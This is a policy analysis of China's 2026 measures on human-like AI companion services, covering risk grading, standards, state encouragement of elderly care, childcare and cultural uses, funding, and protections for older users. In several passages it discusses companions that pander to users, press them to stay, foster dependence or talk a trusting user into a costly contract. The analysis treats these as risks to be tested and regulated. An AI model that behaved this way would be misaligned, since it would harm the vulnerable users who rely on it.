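马 also warns that technical measures can hide a value judgement. A standard can set the size of an AI label even if no one has decided how human-like a companion should be.

马's main proposal is to grade services by how strongly they imitate a person. The scale would cover the strength of the persona, the degree of emotional pandering, the features that keep users coming back and the intensity of continuing interaction. Services that scored higher would have heavier duties on labelling, time limits, protection of minors and exit. The scale would split the measures' single class of companions, with the nightly poetry reciter near the bottom and the jealous virtual husband near the top. Text-only companions would not be underrated, since none of the four factors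 requires a face or a body.

The scale's weakness is that one of its four factors is emotional pandering, which 马 says nobody knows how to measure. The scale could start with the other three, but then a bland character that agreed with everything its user proposed might get a low risk grade.

崔's list of forbidden designs, such as making users feel guilty for leaving, avoids part of this problem because it concerns conduct. A tester could have a simulated user say good night a thousand times and count the replies that pressed him to stay. Pandering might be partly testable in the same way, by having the simulated user say that he will stop taking his medication or seeing his daughter and counting how often the companion agrees. These tests would be easy to repeat after every update. However, they would miss harmful practices that nobody had listed, and they could not show that a particular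 user had been harmed.

崔 proposes that regulators and courts ask in each case whether the user's decision was voluntary and genuine, considering the purpose and length of the interaction. A company could not defend itself just by pointing out that the user knew the companion was an AI. 崔 would also give users separate settings for the functions that most affect the emotional bond, so that they could reduce its intensity. This seems sensible, though the users who most need these settings may be especially unlikely to use them.

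Other scholars would do more of the assessment before launch. The law professor Zhang Li told the Legal Daily (法治日报) that companies should test companion robots in extreme situations during development, and assess and limit interaction designs that might lead to dependence or heavy spending. 董 and 汪 also propose a risk assessment at the start of the process. Early testing is better suited to finding faults that can appear in any conversation, such as agreeing to a dangerous plan, than to detecting an attachment that takes a year to form.

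### No dedicated standard for companions

In November 2026, 马 found separate standards for emotional computing, content labelling, data security and recommendation algorithms, but no integrated standard for human-like interactive services. 马 wants mandatory national standards for the terms, test methods and disclosures these services use, with public consultation, disclosure of interested parties and regular revision.

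TC260's AI working group met on 18 July, three days after the measures took effect, but the reported items did not include a companion standard. According to a July 2026 report on the Sina news site, *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见*, the group discussed a mandatory standard on basic security for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. It also voted on moving six guidance documents towards public comment. The documents cover broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services. A companion that pays bills might come under the agent standard, and one that discusses medicines under the health document, but neither would obviously cover a companion that only keeps someone company.

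TC260 has also published more general guidance. Its ethics and safety guidelines of May 2026 cover the development, provision and use of AI applications, but World Internet Conference (2026) quotes a description of them as a "principle-based and reference technical document". TC260's draft guide of January 2026, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则*, sets out general principles for the security of AI applications. Its named drafting organisations include Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Xiaomi and Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business), alongside state bodies for health, education, broadcasting and emergency management, but no civil affairs body or elderly care organisation. The companies' involvement makes sense because they know their own systems best, but it also supports 马's request for disclosure of interests.

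Additional guidance applies specifically to robots. China's 2026 standards system for humanoid robots covers physical dangers, and 段 and colleagues mention collision protection and emergency stops as safeguards. The Legal Daily (法治日报) reported that an industry group, the China Humanoid Robot 100, issued an appeal on companion humanoids on 4 July, urging companies to guard against ethical and safety risks. On 1 December, Xinhua's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* announced ethics guidelines for developing intelligent robots.

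## What does the encouragement of chosen uses give a provider?

Article 6 gives providers of promoted uses official approval of their line of business. It gives them no money, exemption or faster procedure, so its value depends on whether ministries, local governments and investors act on it.

### From the draft to the final text

Article 6 has two parts. In the first, the state supports home-grown innovation in algorithms, frameworks (the software for building and training models) and chips. It also promotes research on human-like interaction, work on related standards and research on authorising electronic signatures. In the second, it encourages providers to expand "in an orderly way" into the four promoted uses. The draft had only a version of the second part:

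| | Draft | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Support for technology | none | algorithms, frameworks, chips, standards, electronic signatures |
| Named uses | cultural dissemination, elderly companionship | the same two, childcare, support for groups with special needs |
| Condition | "full proof" of safety and reliability | none beyond "in an orderly way" |
| Socialist core values | providers should build an "ecosystem" that conforms to them | moved to other articles |
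| Chapter heading | service norms | promotion and norms of services |

Both lists of uses end with the character *deng*, "and so on", so the named fields are examples. A company that makes AI companions for long-distance lorry drivers could argue that the state encourages its product too.

Dropping the safety condition matters less than it might seem, because the draft required proof of safety only for encouragement, and a company without that proof could still have operated legally. The measures also keep the draft's duty to carry out a security assessment at launch. But an official who cited the draft article to support a companion robot for care homes would have had to ask whether the company had fully proved it safe. The phrase "in an orderly way" concerns the pace of expansion and gives officials no reason to ask for evidence.

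The draft also listed the Science and Technology Progress Law, which deals with state support for research, among its legal bases. The final text no longer names it, though its list ends with "and other" laws. By contrast, PwC noted that the final version of the 2023 generative AI measures added this law, along with new articles encouraging innovation.

### Chips and electronic signatures

Few companion companies design chips or write software frameworks, so support for this work would mainly reach chipmakers and large AI laboratories. A start-up would benefit only if domestic hardware became cheaper or better. The 2023 measures also encouraged home-grown innovation, so the drafters may simply have carried the idea over.

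The reference to electronic signatures is harder to explain. Under Chinese law, a reliable electronic signature has the same force as a handwritten one. According to the trade journal 数字经济 (2026), courts check that the signature belongs to one person, that this person controls the signing, and that any later change to the document can be detected.

The measures do not explain what the research is for. It might concern parents' consent for children under 14, which a provider could collect by electronic signature, and possibly also companions that sign on a user's behalf. Suppose Mr Chen asks Evening Tea, the invented companion app, to renew his phone contract. If the app holds his signing key, it is doubtful that he alone controls the signature, and a companion he trusts could easily persuade him to accept a more expensive contract. In May, the CAC listed unauthorised actions among the risks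 of AI agents. Article 6 supports only research, so a provider cannot rely on it to let a companion sign anything.

### The legal force of "encourage"

In Chinese legislation, "the state encourages" usually states a policy and leaves the money and procedures to other documents. Article 6 mentions no fund, responsible department or application procedure, and the Ministry of Finance did not sign the measures. If a city refused a company a subsidy, the company could not use the article to demand one.

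The rules also contain no article that exempts promoted uses from a duty, according to the full translation by シティユーワ法律事務所. The law professor Zhang Li says in the Legal Daily (法治日报) that companies should complete the necessary ethics review, filing and assessment before a companion robot goes on sale, and he makes no exception for robots that care for people. In practice, promoted uses often carry more duties than others. Childcare is subject to the rules on minors, elderly companionship is subject to Article 15, and support for people with special needs may come under health regulation, while none of these applies to a flirtatious companion sold to healthy adults of 35.

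Encouraged uses don't get faster approval either. The measures require only a security assessment and an algorithm filing, so there is no licence for officials to issue sooner. On 9 November 2026 the CAC opened a single website for filings on generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain, replacing two older systems, as it announced in *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). This should save companies some paperwork, but the notice provides no separate track for promoted uses.

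The encouragement still has some value as a signal. The state has been interested in emotional AI since at least 2017, when, as 董 and 汪 recall, its AI development plan called for assistants capable of emotional interaction. The State Council's 2025 plan aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents, new smart devices and similar applications by 2027. A district official who has to contribute to that target can defend a companion for older people more easily than a virtual boyfriend, because the measures name elderly companionship as a good use. An investor may also conclude that regulators are less likely to shut down a field they have just endorsed.

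Chen Liang, head of the AI law school at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told 郭 that the measures would steer resources towards applications with real social value. In Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), Huang Wenhong of the China Center for Information Industry Development predicts higher compliance costs at first. He expects low-quality services built to attract traffic to decline, and compliant ones in fields such as culture, elderly companionship and special-needs support to benefit later. Both made these forecasts in the weeks around the start date, and Huang's institute belongs to MIIT, which co-issued the measures.

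A company can also easily claim that its service is a promoted use, because the measures set up no procedure for certifying this. It could change a virtual partner's apparent age and clothes and market much the same product as "elderly companionship". Article 8's bans on manipulation and on inducing dependence would still apply, but a local official deciding on a grant would have to examine the service itself rather than rely on its label.

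Encouragement might matter more when regulators use their discretion, for instance when deciding whether to add a fine. An official might be more patient with a reading companion for blind people than with an app that sells virtual kisses. But a company would have no right to such patience and could hardly plan on it.

### The AI sandbox

Under Article 28, the CAC and other departments guide the building of an "AI sandbox security service platform" and encourage providers to use it for innovation and security testing. Engineers use "sandbox" to mean a sealed-off environment where software can fail without hurting anyone, while regulators use it to mean a supervised trial of a new product, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. Article 28 speaks of providers "connecting" to a platform, which fits the engineering meaning better. 董 and 汪 lean towards the regulatory meaning and describe the sandbox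 as a controlled space for trial and error.

A provider could use either kind to test features that would be dangerous to try on real people first. Evening Tea's developers might connect a new version to simulated users, including one who is about to transfer his savings to a fraudster and another who talks of suicide. They could check whether the app recognises the danger, offers help and alerts the emergency contact. They could also test whether a longer memory makes the companion more likely to repeat something a user told it in confidence.

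It is unclear whether the national platform is running. Article 28 does not specify an opening date, conditions for entry, or whether a provider must show regulators its test results. Local sandboxes exist, but according to a commentary on the finance site 中金在线, *打破AI沙盒监管的区域壁垒* (2026), admission in one place does not count nationwide. A Hangzhou company testing an AI companion in several cities might therefore have to apply more than once.

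Shanghai launched a public platform for testing generative AI on 14 September, with the backing of the city's internet regulator (上海经信委, *上海市信息安全测评认证中心发布全国首个生成式人工智能安全测试公共服务平台*, 2026). It tests models for illegal content, bias and factual errors, checks AI labels against the mandatory national standard, detects deepfakes and audits code. It is intended mainly for small and medium-sized companies. The platform would help a start-up with the content and labelling rules, but none of its four functions measures emotional dependence, and the city does not present it as the Article 28 sandbox.

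Joining the sandbox does not limit a provider's liability under the measures. Article 28 contains no waiver, and the penalties in Article 30 have no exception for participants. Under the EU's AI Act, a company in a sandbox must still pay for harm to others, but regulators will not fine it under the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The legal scholar 张广伟 (2024), in *欧盟人工智能监管沙盒制度的功能、局限及其启示*, still considers it a weakness that the European scheme provides no grounds for reducing participants' civil liability. He advises China to define participants' responsibilities, strengthen the incentives to join and improve the rules on leaving.

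Without such rules, a cautious company might hesitate. A good test record could help it persuade a court that it had taken proper care, but a bad one would mean that it knew of the danger and had to act on it if the risk was major.

### Cultural dissemination

Chinese museums use digital characters. In 2022, the National Museum of China introduced a presenter called Ai Wenwen, and the Dunhuang Academy, which looks after the Mogao Caves, introduced one called Jiayao. But a guide that only presents exhibits or answers questions about them falls outside the measures, because it doesn't maintain an emotional relationship with the visitor. Article 6 therefore encourages a more intimate service than most museums offer.

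Suppose a museum in Chengdu creates an AI version of Du Fu, the eighth-century poet who lived in the city. Visitors meet it on a screen and can continue the conversation at home for months. It remembers that one visitor has lost her husband and chooses poems about absence for her. This would be a human-like interactive service, subject to age registration, two-hour reminders and a security assessment at launch. Because it has a face, the draft rules on digital humans that 段 and colleagues describe could also apply.

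The content rules shape what an AI companion may talk about. The socialist core values are an official list of twelve, including patriotism, harmony, equality and the rule of law. In the draft, Article 6 referred to them as an aim for the whole ecosystem, but the list of banned content did not mention them. The final measures dropped the reference in Article 6 but are stricter overall, because Article 8 now forbids content that goes against the core values, and regulators can enforce that ban. Article 8 also bans "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine the official one, especially of the revolution and its heroes.

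Training data must conform to the core values too. The draft also called for datasets that reflect China's "excellent traditional culture", but the final text leaves this out. The omission makes little difference to an AI Du Fu, but it removes a problem for a company developing an AI Beethoven.

辛, writing about the draft, sees this as a basic difference from the United States. She argues that New York and California laws treat an AI companion as a neutral tool, let users decide what kind of bond they want, and intervene mainly in extreme cases such as suicide. China's rules treat users as vulnerable and require companies to build values into the design.

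For a museum, the risk depends heavily on whom the AI imitates. Du Fu wrote about famine and corrupt officials, but criticism of a Tang dynasty court is fairly safe unless a visitor asks him about today's officials. A revolutionary martyr is much riskier. If a student asks whether a famous act of heroism happened as the textbook describes it, an honest account of historians' doubts might count as historical nihilism. The language model could also invent an act of cowardice, which could break the separate law that protects heroes and martyrs. The museum could restrict the martyr to approved answers, but he would then be more like an audio guide than a companion. The content rules probably favour ancient poets and institutions that already hold officially approved material.

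### Childcare and special needs

A photograph published with 钟's article shows children playing with a robot at a free summer holiday class in a village in Hubei, which is one form that AI in childcare can take. 钟 also spoke to a mother whose son became fascinated with an AI chat function before he started school. He stayed up late talking to it, lost interest in playing outside and grew short-tempered. He got angry at another parent for warning him that he was standing at the edge of some steps. His mother blamed the AI for constantly agreeing with him. One mother's account cannot show that the AI caused the change, but it is a reason for caution, because Article 6 encourages new services for this age group.

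A childcare companion cannot play a grandmother because of the ban on virtual relatives. Its developer can consult a voluntary industry guide on offering generative AI to minors, 中国网络空间安全协会's *向未成年人提供生成式人工智能服务安全指引* (2025). Alibaba, ByteDance's Douyin and the China Youth and Children Research Center helped draft it.

The measures do not define "groups with special needs". The phrase could cover an app that helps an autistic man rehearse a job interview, or one that keeps a blind woman company and describes her post to her. Article 6 encourages such services, but no article gives disabled adults special protection.

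To fill this gap, 董 and 汪 borrow a rule from finance, where a firm must check that an investment suits the customer. Before a user with an intellectual disability or mental illness could switch on an intense function, such as a custom-made romantic partner, the provider would assess the user's risk and might limit the function. The user could challenge the result and ask for a human review. A contact person would also have to consent before such a user received emotional companionship. 董 and 汪 insist that this is a form of support and should not restrict access, but a contact who can refuse consent can keep a disabled adult from using a service that the state encourages.

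## Why does China want AI companions for older people?

China has far more older people who need help than its care workers can look after, and its government also hopes to build an industry around their needs. Since 2025, several official policies have called for AI that offers emotional companionship, as well as AI that monitors health or lifts patients. Public money, however, goes mainly to beds, personal care and equipment.

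### Ageing, living apart and the shortage of carers

At the end of 2025, 323.38 million people in China were aged 60 or over, or 23% of the population, according to the official bulletin on ageing, 民政部、全国老龄办's *2025年度国家老龄事业发展公报*. Ten years earlier there were 220 million, as Caixin's *China's Elderly Population Tops 323 Million as Aging Pressures Mount* (2026) notes. The number is projected to exceed 400 million by around 2035, according to Global Times' *China unveils plan to boost childcare, elderly care services with AI, robotics* (2026). Older people will also have fewer children to look after them. China had 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China*.

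Many older people already live apart from their children. In a 2021 government survey, 14.2% lived alone, 45.5% lived only with a spouse and 33.5% lived with children, according to the Japanese think tank NLI Research Institute (2024). Living alone was more common in the countryside than in cities. If these shares still held in 2025, about 46 million lived alone and another 147 million lived only with a spouse. A research centre under MIIT has a lower estimate of "over 130 million" older people living alone or in an "empty nest", as CCTV News (2026) reported in *养老服务机器人如何走进千家万户*. The two sources may define an empty nest differently.

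Neither figure measures loneliness. A widow counts as living alone if her son lives one floor below, but not if she shares a flat with a son who works until ten every night.

In the 2021 survey, 88.4% of older people could live independently. The proportion who had difficulty rose with age, from 6.9% of people in their sixties to 29.2% of those aged 80 and over. The potential market for machines that talk with older people is therefore much larger than the market for machines that wash or lift them.

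The bulletin counts 1.395 million people working in elderly care at the end of 2025, about half of them in care homes and half in community services. Estimates of how many the country needs vary enormously:

- The MIIT centre puts the shortage of carers at over 5 million.
- The news site 环球网 reports a potential need for over 10 million, based on more than 40 million disabled older people and a standard of one carer for every four.
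- A study in Caixin's *Caregiver Shortage Looms Over China as Elderly Care Costs Set to Double* (2026) forecasts a need for over 52 million by 2035. That is more than one for every disabled older person today, so it presumably includes relatives.

All three estimates point to a serious shortage, mainly of people to do physical work such as helping someone out of the bath. An AI companion cannot do that work, but it could save carers some time by answering questions and passing on requests, or keep a person company between visits.

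Older people's wish to stay at home makes the shortage of carers harder to solve. Liu Yuanli, a professor at Peking Union Medical College, told 环球网 that 87% of older people want to receive care at home. A carer who travels between flats can see fewer people in a day than one in a care home. AI companion apps appeal to officials and care companies in large part because they require no travel.

### Government policies since 2017

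In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, the State Council called for assistants capable of emotional interaction. Voice assistants at the time were mostly useful for setting alarms and playing songs. The call set a goal for research, since care homes could not yet buy an assistant of the kind it described.

The next step was to develop the "silver economy", the official term for goods and services for older people. The State Council's general office devoted its Document No. 1 of 2024 to it, and local governments drew up plans to carry out the policy. Chongqing's implementation plan (2024), issued by five municipal departments, aims to have the main parts of the industry in place by 2027, with a growing market and industrial clusters.

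The silver economy policy is broad. The bulletin's chapter on it covers tourist trains, special diets, private pensions and official catalogues of 224 recommended products and services. The chapter mentions eldercare robots but not companionship. The policy is largely commercial, and AI companions are one of many products companies could sell under it.

#### The eldercare robot pilot

In May 2025 MIIT and the Ministry of Civil Affairs launched a pilot for eldercare robots that runs until 2027. The two ministries' notice (2025) invites robot makers to work with care providers, universities and others to improve a product and test it for at least six months. A robot for private homes must go into at least 200 households, and one for communities or care homes must go into at least 20 communities or care homes.

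The notice lists 28 possible uses, plus "other". Most involve physical care, such as turning over a bedridden person, or monitoring, such as raising the alarm after a fall. Only three come under the heading of emotional companionship:

- **Conversation and company.** A robot understands dialect, chats, reads the newspaper aloud, helps its owner relive memories and makes video calls to the children. The same entry includes a robot pet that responds to touch.
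- **Reminders.** A robot tells its owner when to take medicine, eat or go to bed, which has more to do with health than with feelings.
- **Social participation.** Virtual reality connects people to online communities.

Applicants have to estimate how many robots they will deploy, how many people will use them, how often the robots will break down and how satisfied users will be. They can describe other benefits in their own words, but the form has no question about loneliness. The risks they must address include batteries, mechanical defects and data privacy. The listed risk closest to emotional dependence is "defects in human-machine interaction".

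This may be because the notice came out seven months before the draft measures. Still, the pilot does not require anyone to measure whether a companion robot's users feel less lonely or have stopped seeing their friends.

#### "AI Plus" and the ministries' plans

Companionship became much more prominent in August 2025, when the State Council (2025) issued its "AI Plus" opinions on using AI throughout the economy and society. The section on consumption treats companions as consumer products, calling for companion-type applications and more "cognitive and emotional consumption". The section on people's livelihoods treats them more like a social service, calling for AI to provide emotional comfort and companionship and to support elder care, childcare and disability assistance.

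The second passage may also explain the list of promoted uses in Article 6 of the measures, including why the drafters added childcare and special needs to the final text. The same paragraph of the opinions calls for AI to improve cultural dissemination, so it covers all four promoted uses if disability assistance counts as support for "groups with special needs".

The opinions call in general terms for more fiscal support for AI and better use of public procurement, but they do not allocate a sum to companionship. They also set a target of over 90% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2030. These devices include phones, cars and household appliances, so China could reach the target even if no older people used AI companions.

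Ministries then took up the idea. In November 2025, MIIT and five other departments encouraged companies to develop household robots and smart appliances that provide entertainment, health and companionship services, according to 环球网. In January 2026, the Ministry of Civil Affairs issued technology guidance that supports products for emotional companionship, help with meals and walking, and monitoring. GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Civil Affairs* (2026) adds that the ministry wants to use humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces for purposes including "psychological comfort". The ministry, which oversees elderly care, has therefore endorsed AI companionship, although it did not sign the measures.

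#### The November 2026 plan

On 23 November 2026 the NDRC, the Ministry of Civil Affairs, the National Health Commission and the Ministry of Education published a plan, approved by the State Council, for elderly care and childcare services up to 2030. Han Ruidong of the State Information Center, which belongs to the NDRC, told Science and Technology Daily that China still struggled to meet demand for affordable services close to home.

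The plan's main targets concern buildings and care places. Nursing beds, which are for people who need hands-on care, should make up 73% of beds in care homes by 2030, up from 69.9% at the end of 2025. Community care facilities should reach 70% coverage. The government also wants to renovate 2,000 ageing public care homes and improve their care and safety management, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out plan to improve eldercare, childcare services* (2026).

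The plan's paragraph on technology, reproduced in Yicai (2026), encourages AI agents, service robots, wearable devices and exoskeletons (powered frames that support the body) for elderly care. It supports using them in care homes and communities, or setting up areas where people can try them. It also recommends health monitors and assistive devices for care homes. The paragraph does not mention emotional companionship, although a company could present its companion as an AI agent or a service robot. The plan focuses much more on physical care and monitoring than the AI Plus opinions do.

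The government is also promoting human company. In April 2026, the month the five bodies issued the measures, 11 departments published a guideline on mutual-aid elderly care, which consists of voluntary, non-profit services (Yang, 2026, *New mutual aid eldercare plan unveiled*). China also has 80,000 meal sites where over 3 million older people eat each day, and where those who live alone can find company. In 2025, lottery funds provided 300 million yuan to improve 20,000 of these sites.

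### Who pays

Central and local governments spent about 120 billion yuan on services and welfare for older people in 2025, the bulletin reports. That is roughly 370 yuan (about US$55) for each person aged 60 or over. Phoenix Finance (凤凰网财经, 2026) reports the NDRC's figures for investment in 2026, and Li (2026), in *China expands home-based elderly care with subsidies, community services*, gives those for care vouchers. The largest sums have little obvious connection with companions:

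| Funding | Amount | What it pays for | Could it pay for a companion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central investment, 2026 | 14 billion yuan | Over 100,000 nursing beds and over 30,000 childcare places | Unlikely |
| Special treasury bonds, 2026 | Total unclear | About 110,000 items or sets of equipment for public care homes | Perhaps, as equipment |
| Care vouchers, 2026 up to 7 March | 1.72 billion yuan | Services such as personal care and rehabilitation | Unlikely |
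| Long-term care insurance, 2025 | 18.6 billion yuan | Benefits for 1.93 million people | Unlikely |
| Central bank lending programme | 500 billion yuan | Loans for consumer services and elderly care | Perhaps, but the borrower must repay |
| Eldercare robot pilot, 2025–2027 | No sum in the notice | Publicity and unspecified support | Yes, for selected projects |

The government started the vouchers in pilot areas in July 2025 with 1.16 billion yuan, as China Daily reported, and then extended them nationwide. They are for people with moderate to severe disabilities. By early March 2026, nearly 900,000 people had received vouchers that year, worth about 1,900 yuan each on average.

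Mr Chen, the 78-year-old who talks to the invented app Evening Tea every evening, would not qualify for a voucher because he can look after himself. He or his children would probably have to pay for the app, unless his district bought it for its residents.

A companion device might also qualify for government subsidies for products that make homes safer or easier for older people to live in. The government has drawn up a list of suggested products. According to the bulletin, the policy led to sales of 7.21 million items, but there is no breakdown to show how many, if any, were talking robots rather than products such as grab rails or special beds.

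Public purchasing could matter more than subsidies to individuals. A public care home using bond money to replace its equipment could buy a companion robot for the common room at no charge to residents. However, it would have to choose between the robot and equipment such as hoists and adjustable beds, which also protect staff from back injuries.

Local governments may contribute too. The notice for the robot pilot encourages provincial authorities to support the projects they recommend with money and other resources. Haidian, a district of Beijing with many universities and technology companies, has published a draft plan for AI in elderly care for 2026 to 2028. The draft proposes smart communities, smart care homes and an industrial park, and aims to make the district a national model by 2028.

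Price is one reason AI companions may spread faster than machines for physical care. Li Mengwei of the MIIT centre told CCTV News that a nursing robot with a fairly full range of functions often costs several hundred thousand yuan, far more than an ordinary family can afford. She suggests selling devices together with insurance and services to lower the cost. A companion app can run on a phone the user already owns. Officials who want to reach millions of people at home quickly can do so far more cheaply with companion apps than with nursing robots, even if many of those people need physical help more.

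### Products in use

One of the larger schemes with a published number of users is in the Yuexiu Road area of Tianjin, which has 3.6 million older residents. More than 22,000 of them live in the area, and 30% of that group have a desktop robot called You'aixiaoxin, according to China Daily's *Large AI models, terminals transform eldercare* (2026). That comes to about 6,600 people. The technology company Baidu and a local care operator, Zhongmin Jukang, developed the scheme.

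Zhang Weirong, 76, uses the device to order lunch. He says what he wants, Baidu's language model turns the request into an order, and the system sends it to a community canteen. He can collect the meal or have someone deliver it. Residents can also use the network to reach volunteers and community doctors. It is unclear how much of the cost residents pay.

This is useful, but mostly an ordering service. If the robot only arranges meals and visits, it probably falls outside the measures. The measures would apply if it also stored details about Mr Zhang's late wife and talked to him about her every evening, because that is sustained emotional interaction.

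Zhan Hengbo, the chairman of Zhongmin Jukang, says that each carer can now support 120 to 150 older people, up from 20 to 30. The company has an interest in reporting a high number. The increase comes at least partly from easier communication and dispatching. If the carers also made home visits, having five times as many clients could mean fewer visits for each, and the robot might end up replacing human company that it had helped to reduce.

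Many other new products help people move. At a Shanghai trade fair in June 2026, Ageronx showed a wheelchair costing about 10,000 yuan (roughly US$1,500) that locks automatically when its user stands up, according to China Daily's *AI opens new pathways in eldercare* (2026). Another manufacturer, Sweetrich, had a wheelchair that uses laser sensors to brake and steer around obstacles. Hong Liang, who represented a Shanghai civil affairs company at the fair, said that older visitors and their families now look first for AI wheelchairs and exoskeletons. Visitors to a trade fair are not a representative sample, but Hong's account suggests that many families need help with mobility more urgently than they need companionship.

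CCTV News also tried out a three-kilogram knee exoskeleton that can assist walking for up to six hours. Another device, from a vocational college in Yueyang, helps bedridden people with toilet care. Users control the device through a headband by turning their head or blinking. It is unclear how many people use either device at home.

### Forecasts and actual use

The market forecasts are far more impressive than the known numbers of users. The MIIT centre's report of May 2026 predicts that China's market for eldercare robots will exceed 10 billion yuan this year. Care homes make up about half of the market, community services 30% and private homes 20%, though the home market is growing fastest. The report puts annual growth at about 42% for companion robots, which would double that market in two years, and 32% for nursing robots. But a very small market can grow quickly, so the growth rate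 is a poor guide to how many people use companion robots.

The centre has reason to favour the robot industry, because it belongs to a ministry that promotes the industry and it also helps to organise the eldercare robot pilot. That makes its criticisms more persuasive. It finds that some products work better in demonstrations than in everyday life and that long-term use is low. Sales figures don't show this, because they include robots that are hardly used after they are bought.

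Companies' figures for their potential reach can also be misleading. The home-services platform 58到家, which works with a robotics company, told 环球网 that connecting more than 45 million households makes it an ideal testing ground for AI. Those households are customers for services such as cleaning, and it is unclear from the figure how many have a robot.

The official bulletin has no figure for how many older people use an AI companion, although it gives precise figures for many other things, such as the 16,900 lifts China installed in older housing estates in 2025 and the 155,000 low-floor and low-entry buses now in service.

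## How are older users protected?

Article 15 of the measures requires providers to guide older people in healthy use, warn them prominently of risks, respond promptly to their questions and calls for help, and protect their legal rights. In a crisis, older users get the same protection as everyone else. The draft would have barred providers from offering older people AI imitations of their relatives. The final text drops this ban, so a company may offer a widow a chatbot that talks like her late husband or her living son, as long as it follows the other rules.

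### From the draft to the final text

The CAC's draft dealt with older users mainly in Articles 11 and 13. The final text, in the translation by シティユーワ法律事務所, covers the same ground in Articles 12, 13 and 15:

| | Draft | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency contact | Required from minors and older users at registration (11); providers also guide older users to name one (13) | Part of the "necessary information" that providers require from users generally (12) |
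| When the provider must alert the contact | Danger to an older user's life, health or property (13); any user's explicit talk of suicide or self-harm (11) | Any user's major financial loss, or clear signs of a life-threatening state such as self-harm (13) |
| Help for the user | Psychological support or emergency help for older users (13); a human takes over in suicide cases (11) | "Corresponding" help, in a form the provider chooses (13) |
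| Imitated relatives | Forbidden for older users (13) | Forbidden for minors only (14) |
| Guidance and warnings | No separate duty towards older users beyond guidance on contacts | Guidance on healthy use, prominent warnings, prompt responses (15) |
| Fraud | Internal system against telecom and online fraud (8) | Not named among the internal systems (9) |

Asking all users for an emergency contact makes sense, because a divorced man of 45 can be as alone in a crisis as a widower of 75. The draft would have required one only from minors and older people. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a healthy adult may leave the field blank, but Article 13 can hardly work without a contact. 钟 found that the companion apps EVE and MoMood require adults to enter their name, identity number and an emergency contact's mobile number. Chinese identity numbers include the date of birth, so these apps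 can also identify older users. The measures do not set an age at which Article 15 begins to apply, though China's law on the rights of older people sets the threshold at 60.

The final text protects older users less than the draft did in one respect. Suppose a caller posing as a police officer tells Mr Chen, the 78-year-old user of the invented app Evening Tea, to transfer 3,000 yuan, and Mr Chen mentions this to the app. Under the draft, a danger to his property was enough for the app to alert his daughter, but the final text requires a "major" loss and does not define the term. The sum may be most of his monthly pension, but a company that sets one threshold for all its users could easily fail to count it as major.

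An alert can also go to the wrong person. A nephew who is draining his aunt's savings may well be her emergency contact, and neither version provides for a second contact. Other users may not want their children to know about their spending. 辛 writes in Legal Affairs Reference that regulators will have to keep working on how to balance users' autonomy with necessary protection.

Article 15 is mostly about information. A company could probably meet it with a large-print guide, a clear warning and a staffed telephone line. The article sets no response time, and its final duty is only to safeguard rights that older people already have. Latham & Watkins say the measures give elderly users "heightened protections". That is fair relative to what other adults get, but much less so relative to the draft.

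段 and colleagues call the approach to older users "encouragement plus constraint" and write that the measures strictly forbid using human-like traits to manipulate them. Article 15 contains no such prohibition, so it must come from the general bans in Article 8, which protect younger adults just as much.

### Why the ban disappeared

The deleted sentence forbade services that simulate an older user's relatives or "persons in a specific relationship" with the user. The second phrase could have covered an old friend, a former colleague or a favourite nurse. The sentence also didn't make clear whether it applied only to imitations of real people, so it might have banned even a "grandson" the company had invented.

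No official reason for the deletion is known. 郭's report for the state press on the day the measures took effect lists the prohibitions and the promoted uses but does not mention the change. Officials do not seem to have explained the original ban in much detail either. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* summarises an official commentary on the draft by Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Li warned of privacy breaches, irrational emotional dependence and poor age checks, but the summary does not mention the imitation of relatives.

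Any explanation is therefore inference, and there are at least four candidates:

- **Promotion.** The ban would have closed off an obvious product in a field that the state encourages. The draft encouraged elderly companionship too, so this cannot be the whole story, but the final text strengthened the encouragement in the same revision that removed the ban.
- **Enforcement.** Mr Chen could name his companion after his son and ask it to call him Dad. To prevent this, the provider would have to know who his relatives are and watch for their names.
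- **Division of labour.** The CAC published separate draft rules on digital virtual humans a week before the final measures. 段 and colleagues explain that the measures govern how an algorithm interacts with people, while the virtual-human rules govern whose identity it takes on. Officials may have decided that imitation belonged in the second set.
- **Fairness.** A widow of 59 could have talked to an imitation of her husband every evening and then lost it on becoming an "older" user.

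Difficulty of enforcement is the least convincing explanation on its own, because Article 14 still forbids virtual relatives for minors, and a teenager can rename a companion as easily as Mr Chen can. Promotion and division of labour fit the timing better, and both could be true, since a drafter under pressure from industry would more readily drop a ban if other rules seemed likely to cover the subject.

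The headline of Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) limits the ban on virtual relatives to minors. Older people in China now have much the same choice of simulated relatives as other adults. For adults, the change also weakens a contrast that 辛 drew when only the draft existed, between China's treatment of users as vulnerable and American states' practice of letting users choose the kind of bond they form.

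### Comfort and choice, deception and fraud

Some families want these imitations. In *在数字中永生，赛博空间重塑告别*, 王亚冉 (2026) describes how people who once crossed mountains to sweep a grave can now use AI to recreate a dead relative's face and voice on a screen. Huang's *The Appeal Mechanism, Ethical Dilemma and Value Guidance of AI Resurrection* lists emotional connection, keeping memories, passing on a family's wisdom and making money among the needs that such "resurrection" meets.

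Another argument is that older people should be able to choose for themselves. A mentally able woman of 70 may decide whom to marry and how to spend her savings, and it is odd to forbid her a conversation that her 50-year-old daughter may have. The person being imitated may also be alive. A son who works on a ship for months at a time might record his voice so that an app can use it to read the newspaper to his mother.

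In *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*, 陈兵 (2026), who heads the competition law research centre at Nankai University, expects virtual humans that give emotional support to become a source of growth in the silver economy. The paper does not specifically discuss virtual humans that imitate relatives. A grandson's voice would probably be better than a stranger's at persuading many older people to take their medicine, but it could also persuade them to buy medicine they don't need.

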